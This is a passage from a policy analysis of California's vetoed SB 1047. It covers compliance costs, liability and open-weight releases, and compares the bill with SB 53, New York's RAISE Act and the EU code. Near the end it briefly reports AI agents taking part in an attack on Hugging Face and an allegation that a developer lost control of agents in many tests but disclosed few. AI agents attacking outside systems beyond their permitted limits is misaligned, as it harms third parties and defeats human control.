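| Auditor's fee | $300,000 | $2 million |
| **Total cost** | **$675,000** | **$9.5 million** |
| Share of a $100 million training run | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Share of a $1 billion training run | 0.07% | 0.95% |

That is equivalent to between three-quarters of a full-time employee and seven or eight full-time employees. The high case would have been a noticeable expense for a company that only just reached the bill's threshold, but less than one percent of the cost of a run for a company spending $1 billion on each. A company that trained one $100 million model and kept it on the market for three years would have paid for everything except the test records three times, which comes to $24.5 million in the high case.

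Developers that train several models a year would have paid less per model. If a company trained four, and only the costs of test records and signed statements grew in proportion, its yearly total would rise to about $1.1 million in the low case and $17 million in the high case. If each training run cost $1 billion, that would be between 0.03 and 0.4 percent of its training spending.

These totals would be small compared with the cost of the testing itself. OpenAI's search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards used more than 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $1.9 million at the October 2026 price of an H100. A developer that had never tested for catastrophic risk would have had to pay for testing like that as well as for the records.

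### What a week's delay would cost

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion. Suppose a new model would add 5 percent to sales and reaches the market a week late:

$17 billion ÷ 13 weeks × 5% ≈ $65 million

A year of paperwork would cost $9.5 million in the high case, roughly what Anthropic would lose from a one-day delay. In the low case, it would cost less than Anthropic would lose from a two-hour delay.

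The loss in profit would be smaller, because serving customers costs money and some of them would buy a week later. The result also depends heavily on the company's size. A year earlier, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, the same week's delay would have cost it about $5.4 million, less than the high estimate for paperwork.

At 2026 revenues, a developer would have had good reason to spend freely on compliance staff if that kept a launch on time. The test records were the only part of this paperwork due before use, so they were the part that could have delayed a launch. They would have cost $125,000 in the low case, and a one-day launch delay to finish them would have cost about 75 times that in lost sales.

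## Could fear of liability have slowed open releases or driven developers away?

Even a developer that could meet SB 1047's duties cheaply might have withheld a model because its lawyers feared a lawsuit. Opponents worried most about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) objected in an August 6 Fortune op-ed that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused its model. Representative Zoe Lofgren made the same complaint the next day in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. Meta, which made the Llama open-weight models, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a June letter quoted by the Washington Examiner.

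The full argument runs as follows:

1. The developer is responsible for harm done with copies of its model that other people have modified.
2. It cannot predict or prevent every modification.
3. It therefore withholds the model, trains a weaker one or leaves California.

Wiener correctly replied to Meta that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing", but developers could still choose to stop releasing models openly. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* described startups' fear that Meta and others would close off their models to reduce their liability.

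### Responsibility for modified models

Developers would have been responsible for most modified copies of their models. Another company would have taken over a developer's duties only if its fine-tuning reached the bill's $10 million threshold. Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight* presented this threshold as protection for open developers. Gandhi worked for Encode Justice, a youth organization that co-sponsored the bill.

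The threshold would not have relieved developers of responsibility for cheap modifications, which were the main worry. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out in July 2024 that fine-tuning can easily remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The California Chamber of Commerce gave the example of someone fine-tuning a model on weapons data that the original developer had never used. If that fine-tuning had cost $50,000, the original developer's duties would still have extended to the modified copy. The developer could not have escaped them through a license, because the bill would have voided any contract that shifted liability under it to users in exchange for access to a model.

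However, the developer only had to take reasonable care over those copies. The bill listed four things for a court to consider:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols for similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

None of these depends on whether the developer predicted the particular modification that caused the harm. Suppose a developer spends weeks trying to strip out its model's safeguards and finds that the stripped model helps an attacker no more than a textbook would. If someone finds a cleverer modification two years later, the developer has a good defense. Its defense would be poor if it had never tested a modified copy.

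The Chamber asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not completely rule out a critical harm. A release could still be reasonable, because reasonable care does not require removing all risk.

#### What the bill excluded

The LessWrong post *my takes on sb 1047* called the bill's exclusion for publicly available information unclear, because the "ordinary person" of tort law seems to know very little about computers. But the exclusion applied to information an ordinary person could get, even if they didn't already know it. A software flaw described on a public website would probably have qualified even if few readers understood it. The exclusion covered only information, so it would not have protected a developer whose model carried out an attack itself.

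Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, gave an example of how far liability might have reached. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page opposing the bill from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, quotes it. A hacker who writes poor English asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email, then uses it to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. The hacker writes all the malicious code. Ball was criticizing an earlier draft, and the developer would have had a strong defense under the final bill. Its cyberattack clause covered a model that conducted an attack or gave precise instructions for one, and a professional-sounding email is unlikely to count as either. The Attorney General could still have tried the catch-all clause on harms of comparable severity, but would have had to show that the email materially enabled the disaster.

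A model that helps attackers find software flaws also helps defenders fix them, and *Understanding AI* pointed out that it was unclear whether a developer could use such benefits to justify the risk. The four factors do not mention benefits, but the list was not exhaustive. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence law, more than its alternatives, takes account of the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. A court would probably have listened to a developer's argument about benefits, but the company's lawyers could not have counted on it.

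### What a developer could already be sued for

Even without SB 1047, a developer might have to pay for somebody else's misuse of its model. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explained that everyone already has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. They gave the example of a company that releases a powerful model without checking how people might misuse it or adding reasonable safeguards, and a criminal who then uses the model to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They thought it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law, even though the damage is far below SB 1047's $500 million threshold.

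The law was unsettled because almost no court had decided whether AI developers are liable when others misuse their models. A defendant can often escape liability if the misuse was unforeseeable, but that would be hard for AI companies to argue because they had publicly warned about serious misuse. Courts might still differ from state to state, as they have over whether gun makers are liable for shootings.

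Existing law could prove stricter than the bill. If a court treated frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, a developer might be liable for harm no matter how careful it had been. Van der Merwe and colleagues considered this possible but noted that courts rarely classify new activities as abnormally dangerous.

| | Existing negligence law | What SB 1047 would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | People who suffered harm | The Attorney General |
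| When | Usually after the harm | Before harm too, for an injunction |
| Which models | Any | Covered models and their derivatives only |
| Standard | Reasonable care | Reasonable care, plus specific duties such as the audit |
| Evidence | Whatever the victim can obtain | A published protocol and audit report, and test records |
| Money | Damages | Fines as well, within the bill's limits |
| Contracts | Can sometimes limit the duty | Void if they shift liability under the bill |

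The bill would therefore have changed a careless developer's chance of losing in court more than the standard of care. Its records would have helped victims to prove their case, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts often treat breach of a safety law as powerful evidence of negligence. The effect on a developer's expected costs depends on three numbers:

Expected damages = chance of a disaster × chance of losing in court × size of the damages

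Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of contributing to a $1 billion disaster, and the bill would raise the developer's chance of losing the case from 20 to 60 percent:

0.1% × 20% × $1 billion = $200,000

0.1% × 60% × $1 billion = $600,000

The extra $400,000 a year would hardly stop a company from releasing a model that cost over $100 million to train. If the chance of disaster were 5 percent, the extra cost would be $20 million, and the company would have a much stronger reason to wait. These numbers are hypothetical, and a real developer would not know its own.

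Uncertainty might therefore have mattered more than the average cost. Understanding AI predicted that a good lawyer would advise caution if the law could be read to impose millions of dollars of liability, and that for Meta this would mean not releasing open-weight models above the threshold. But existing law was uncertain too, and Meta still released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. This suggests the risk of a lawsuit alone was not enough to deter it, at least for a model that capable.

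According to Ramakrishnan, courts have since begun to hear the first major group of injury lawsuits over general-purpose AI models, including suits over suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. SB 1047 would have made it harder for developers to avoid liability by not investigating, because it would have required them to assess a model before using or releasing it.

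### Shutdown and the problem of recall

Li predicted that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would fear that someone could delete the models they built on. Lofgren thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time.

The final bill did not require a shutdown switch in downloaded models, as Wiener told Lofgren on August 11 in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus corrected Li's article on the same point in *Dear Fei-Fei*. Critics had some excuse for the mistake, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had summarized the draft's shutdown rule in a way that applied the words "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives and not to the covered model itself, even though it had assured open-source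 developers in June that they were safe.

The misunderstanding persisted after the amendments. In September, Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* quoted the law professor Mark Lemley as saying that open-source companies could not ensure that an off switch worked on modified copies, though the bill would not have required them to. Lemley also thought compliance would remain a significant burden for these companies despite the amendments, whereas supporters believed the amendments had largely settled the open-source concerns, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

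Lemley had a point about the burden, because an open-weight developer cannot recall its model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close an abuser's account and improve its filters the same day it discovers the misuse. A company that has released the weights can take down the download page, but existing copies will keep working.

The bill required developers to consider what happened when someone removed a model's safeguards, so an open-weight developer would have had to judge its model largely by what it could do without them. That leads to two very different results:

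- **The stripped model cannot materially help anyone cause a critical harm.** The developer could release it about as quickly as a closed model, after testing it in its modified forms.
- **The stripped model can.** A closed developer might still release it behind filters and account checks. An open developer would have to remove the dangerous ability, show that the remaining risk was reasonable, or keep the weights private.

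In the second case, the bill might have prevented an open release altogether. Under SB 1047, a developer could hardly have openly released a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

Two smaller features of the bill would also have been awkward for open developers. The bill required traceability, though only as far as reasonably possible, and open developers could not have used server logs to trace what downloaded copies did. Also, when a court compared a developer's protocol with those of its peers, most peers at the frontier would have been closed developers, whose safeguards an open developer could not match.

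Whether blocking a release would be harmful depends on how dangerous the model is. Understanding AI agreed with Mowshowitz that releases should be stopped if they put humanity's survival at risk, but doubted that this held for more ordinary risks. It compared the bill to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody would turn a truck into a bomb. Lofgren cited a July 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. The report was good evidence about the models of 2024, but the bill applied to larger ones that developers had not yet released.

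### Would Meta's releases have been late?

SB 1047 would probably not have delayed any open-weight model that Meta released in 2024 or 2025. Meta's 2024 models came out before the bill would have taken effect, and even the largest was well below the bill's threshold.

In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. A common rule of thumb estimates a model's training computing from the number of parameters it uses at once and the number of tokens (pieces of text or other data) it learns from. According to Meta's published figures, Scout uses 17 billion parameters at once and trained on about 40 trillion tokens, more than Maverick did:

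6 × 17 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 4.1×10^24 operations

That is about 4 percent of the bill's threshold. Meta also used a much larger unreleased model, Behemoth, as a teacher. If Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training took about 5.2×10^25 operations. Counting the teacher would still have left the total well under the threshold. By the same method, training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open-weight model of the time, took about 3.3×10^24 operations. These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, but it would have had to use far more computing than the main training to change the answer.

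Open developers might have felt the bill's effects later, as their models grew. One response would have been to stay just below the threshold, which means training a weaker model than planned. The size of that loss depends on how quickly training methods improve:

Years behind = log₂(planned computing ÷ computing used) × years for better methods to halve the computing needed

If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a developer that cut a training run from 2×10^26 operations to 10^26 to avoid the law would have reached the larger run's ability a year late. Cutting a run from 5×10^26 to 10^26 would have put it about 2.3 years behind. Testing might have taken only a few weeks, so avoiding the law could have slowed an open developer more than obeying it. A company would have shrunk its run only if it feared that it could never lawfully release the larger model.

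Li also feared for universities, which rely on open models for teaching and research. Li acknowledged that no university was close to spending $100 million on computing for one model, so the danger to them was that companies would withhold models. If public funding had let universities train models of that size, private universities such as Stanford would have had a developer's duties. Public universities might have been exempt, because the bill's definition of a "person" ended with "any other nongovernmental organization".

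### Would leaving California have helped?

A developer probably could not have escaped SB 1047 by moving its headquarters. Wiener and Gandhi both said the duties depended on doing business in California. The bill's wording was broader and less clear. It defined a developer as any person who trained a covered model, and did not mention location or doing business there.

The limits would therefore have come from the US Constitution. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although most of the affected farms were in other states. SB 1047 went further, because it regulated training and internal use as well as sales. A company in Texas could have argued that California had no power over how it trained a model there. Leaving California would have strengthened that argument, but the company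 would have had to win in court before it could safely ignore the bill.

| Move | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Move the headquarters but keep selling in California | Little or none |
| Train the model in another state | A possible constitutional challenge |
| Put the model in a separate subsidiary | A court could hold the whole group liable if the purpose was to avoid liability unreasonably |
| Release an open-weight model everywhere except California | Doubtful, because people can copy the weights across state lines |
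| Stop doing any business in California | Probably an escape, at the price of the California market |

Leaving the California market would have been very expensive. A developer that earns $10 billion a year, with 5 percent of it from California, would lose $500 million in annual sales. The high estimate for the bill's yearly paperwork was $9.5 million, less than one-fiftieth as much. Only a developer that expected a very costly security upgrade, or a ban on its main product, would have had a financial reason to leave. Encina's forecast of widespread departures is therefore hard to believe for the large companies that the bill covered.

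Companies also stay in California for its engineers and investors. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies Silicon Valley, as saying reasonable rules with a small compliance burden would not drive the industry away. Chamber of Progress expected the threat of perjury charges to make developers leave, but the August amendments removed that threat.

California adopted a frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, and no frontier developer appears to have left the state because of it. Elon Musk's AI business now belongs to SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas, but Musk announced SpaceX's move there in July 2024 and blamed a California law about schools.

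This is weak evidence about SB 1047. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report what they do, and a press release on the California State Senate website described it as turning their existing voluntary commitments into law. A company might accept that and still object to a ban on releasing dangerous models. Little more than a year has passed, and a large company can take longer than that to move. The location of a company's headquarters also wouldn't reveal the effect Li and Lofgren feared most, since Meta could stop releasing its best models openly without leaving Menlo Park.

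## Have the frontier AI rules adopted since slowed developers?

Since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the main developers have released models at least as often as before. This is evidence against the idea that requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents would delay models by months. It is weaker evidence about SB 1047, because the later rules leave out most of the duties that could have delayed a developer.

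### What the newer rules require

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the stricter bill. SB 53's heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. For each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessment, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The law doesn't set a standard for these disclosures, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer has to explain whether and how it manages the risk of a disaster causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

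SB 53 also covers internal use, but staff can start using a model before the developer has assessed it, which SB 1047 would have prohibited. According to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. If a model is ready the day after the company sends a summary, staff can start using it at once.

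New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so any slowdown it has caused so far can only have come from developers preparing for it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including a revenue test for large developers.

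In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

The code is closer to SB 1047's preconditions than either state law is. A signatory must assess a model's risks and write a report on them before release. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it set in advance. SB 1047 would instead have let a court decide whether the risk was unreasonable.

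| SB 1047 duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published protocol | Yes | Yes | Framework goes to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary only if needed |
| Security before training | Framework describes it | Framework describes it | Security duties, but no check before training |
| Assessment before release | Summary due at release | Summary due at release | Yes |
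| Assessment before internal use | No, periodic summaries | No, periodic summaries | Partly |
| Ban on unreasonable risk | No | No | Only by the developer's own criteria |
| Full shutdown | No | No | No |
| Yearly compliance audit | No | No | No, but outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Incident report in 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
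| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, mostly through a separate EU law |
| Fine of 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million (December 2025 version) | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

#### Audits and shutdown

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that the legislature removed the requirement before the final vote. Instead of being audited, developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. New York's legislature also dropped an audit requirement after fierce opposition.

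Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, requires outside audits, and the first of them should give better evidence about SB 1047's audit than anything in California. The EU code's requirement is narrower because it covers tests of a model, not the company's compliance with the law. Developers can also skip the EU evaluation if their model is similar to one already judged safe or if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

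None of the newer laws in California, New York or Illinois requires a shutdown capability, and European legislators never considered one. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. This is evidence against the common assumption that the bill was a milder American version of the EU's rules, although the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covers many more models than SB 1047 would have.

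#### Penalties

We can't infer from SB 53 how a developer would have responded to SB 1047's fines, because SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is too small. For a model that used $1 billion of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first harmful violation. If a week's delay would cost Anthropic about $65 million in sales, as assumed earlier, a $1 million fine equals the sales lost in less than three hours of delay.

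European fines can be larger than either. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion. But the AI Act lets the European Commission impose these fines only from August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began.

### Attempts to override state law

A developer might have spent little complying with SB 53 if it expected the federal government to override it. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws they thought stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also created a task force to sue states and outlined limits on their federal funding.

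An executive order can't repeal a state law. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law to replace the states' rules. In November, Moses (2026) still listed SB 53 as current law in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, but warned that the federal task force's targets included California's laws.

The federal government also became more willing to intervene over dangerous models in 2026. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, the White House briefly considered requiring a review before release, but its June order made the review voluntary. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a federal center test models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had. If releases had slowed in 2026, it would have been hard to tell whether state law or this testing was the cause.

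### Enforcement so far

The first public dispute over SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a broken commitment could be a violation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

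This is the main way SB 53 could delay a release. The law doesn't specify how much testing is enough, but a company that has promised a safeguard must provide it or change the promise. The effect therefore depends on how much each company promises. In this case, the model was already on sale when the complaint arrived.

Nobody routinely checks whether companies keep their promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group quoted Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough". Mission Local reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at a hearing on August 10, 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If some companies were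 doing less than the law required, the steady flow of releases would show that a weakly enforced law does little to slow developers. It would be poor evidence of how much full compliance would slow them.

#### The Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 requires developers to report a short list of events, such as death, injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way outside an evaluation. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. An official from the state's emergency services office told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Since this attack didn't require a report, the reporting rule has probably taken up little of any company's time.

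Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He may be right, because the agents acted on their own against an outside company. But whether the bill required a report would have depended partly on how much access the agents gained. Hugging Face found that they had reached five customer datasets but had not affected other models or software packages on the site.

On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported his allegation that the company had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Reporting 80 incidents under SB 1047 would have cost $4 million at the high estimate of $50,000 a report, though many of the incidents would probably not have met the bill's test.

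The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and an 1872 public nuisance statute. It doesn't cite SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over breaches of other laws. The Attorney General wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those practices. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The total would reach $100 million if each defendant had committed 20,000 violations, so the penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations.

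Opponents of SB 1047 feared that it would let the Attorney General stop a developer's work through the courts. In this lawsuit, he is now asking for binding orders against a frontier developer under much older laws. SB 1047 would have given him more specific duties to cite and let him act before anything went wrong, but developers faced part of the legal risk without it.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The state had opened its investigation in September, the month OpenAI released Astra. Four days before Bonta sued, advocacy groups asked a court to halt further development at five leading AI companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A court order in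 either case could slow a developer far more than SB 53's paperwork.

### What developers have said about the burden

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it became law. In August 2026, after the break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Companies seldom ask to strengthen a rule that is delaying their products, so the request suggests that OpenAI found SB 53 bearable. But OpenAI also had other motives. It was under investigation or expected to be, and a stricter law would also have bound its competitors.

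Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. The company's Frontier Compliance Framework covers all three sets of rules, so complying with the second and third probably cost it less than complying with the first. That saving would shrink if states required different audits or deadlines. New York already has a 72-hour reporting deadline, so a company can't simply reuse a process built around California's 15 days.

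Meta's refusal to sign the EU code suggests the opposite, since the company evidently thought signing would burden it. But Meta was still bound by the AI Act and had to show compliance by other means. A company's decision to sign or refuse is a poor substitute for records of staff time spent on compliance, and companies make such decisions partly for political reasons.

### Releases withheld in one region

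Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that developers would keep models out of California, and pointed to products missing from Europe. Companies have delayed AI products in Europe by months, but the best-known delays involved laws other than frontier AI rules.

| Product | What happened | Reason | Kind of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Order from the data protection regulator | Privacy |
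| Google's Bard | EU launch slipped from June to July 2023 | Irish regulator wanted more information | Privacy |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Withheld from the EU from 2024 | Meta called European regulation unpredictable; the dispute centered on training with users' data | Mainly privacy |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached iPhones in the EU about five months after the United States | Rules on working with competitors' products | Competition |
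| Claude Mythos and Fable | US government blocked access for people who were not US citizens, June 2026 | Export control order | National security |

All four European delays began before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for the largest general-purpose models took effect. Meta may also have been anticipating those duties, but privacy law was the immediate obstacle.

These cases support part of the opponents' argument, that a large company will withhold a product from a rich market of hundreds of millions of people if it dislikes the legal risk. But privacy law can make the data in a finished model unlawful to use, which is difficult to fix, while SB 53 requires developers to publish documents about the model. SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk would have been closer to privacy law, since a developer might have had to change the model or its safeguards before releasing it.

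The federal order on Mythos and Fable, which CSIS describes, restricted a frontier model more directly than any of the state laws has. The administration that issued it had spent the previous year opposing state regulation of AI.

### Have releases become less frequent?

A law that delays every model by the same amount will barely change the average time between releases. Suppose a company releases a model every 60 days, and a new law adds 20 days of work to each one. The first model released under the law comes 80 days after the previous one, but later models are again 60 days apart because each is 20 days late. A fixed delay would therefore be easiest to see in the gap that includes January 1, 2026.

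| Developer | Earlier gaps | Gap that includes January 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 22, 2025) to Opus 4.1 (August 5): 75 days; Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 (November 24): 111 days | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (February 5, 2026): 73 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) to GPT-5.1 (November 12): 97 days; GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 (December 11): 29 days | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex (February 5, 2026): 56 days |
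| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 25, 2025) to Gemini 3 Pro (November 18): 238 days | Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 19, 2026): 93 days |

None of the three companies took unusually long. Anthropic's gap was the shortest of its three, and OpenAI's fell between its earlier two. If SB 53 had added three months to each release, the delay would have been visible unless all three companies had planned extraordinarily fast launches.

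A duty can also slow every release if it takes up the time of a small team that works on each new model. The gaps between releases would then stay longer, but so far they have become shorter. Anthropic published at least five system cards between April 7 and September 1, 2026. In the same period of 2025, it had two launches, the Claude 4 models in May and Opus 4.1 in August. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, while its only new flagship in the same weeks of 2025 was Gemini 3 Pro.

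#### What the gaps can't show

The figures vary too much to reveal a short delay. OpenAI's two earlier gaps differed by 68 days, so an extra week would not stand out. Faster research could also hide a larger effect. If better tools would have cut a 75-day gap to 60 days and the law added 10, the gap would be 70 days, and the law would seem to have caused no delay. Competition might also hide some of the law's burden, because a company afraid of falling behind can move staff from other work to keep a launch on time.

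The year 2025 is also not a clean "before" period, because the EU's duties began that August and developers had from late September to prepare for SB 53. Comparing these companies with developers the laws don't cover would help, but the leading American developers all do business in California, and most also sell in Europe.

The number of releases is a crude measure of progress because companies now sell models in more sizes, and one large advance may matter more than four small updates. Public release dates also don't show when staff first used a model, the stage SB 1047 was most likely to have delayed.

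The clearest delay of 2026 came when OpenAI chose to hold back Astra under its Preparedness Framework. SB 53 had given that framework legal force, so ignoring it would have been riskier than in 2024. OpenAI might have waited anyway. Still, a disclosure law can delay a model if it makes a developer's promise to stop legally binding.

### The duties that remain untested

SB 53 and the EU code are a fair test of SB 1047's requirement for a written protocol. Developers have written, published and updated such documents without visibly interrupting their releases. California's whistleblower and incident-reporting rules are also similar enough to SB 1047's to suggest that those requirements would not have delayed a model, though SB 1047 would have required more incident reports, and sooner.

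Experience since January 2026 provides much less evidence about the duties that worried developers most. None of the three sets of rules provides evidence about the effects of requiring reasonable security before training, the full shutdown, the yearly compliance audit or a court-enforceable ban on unreasonable risk. Only the EU code provides evidence about any part of the assessment before internal use.

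In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and expects California to need stronger outside assessment and better incident reports. Some of the SB 1047 duties that SB 53 left out may yet return. California now has a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors, which must publish its criteria by May 2027, and a register of AI auditors that starts in 2029. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors placed inside companies, and kill switches. The recommendations were due on November 16, the day Bonta sued OpenAI.
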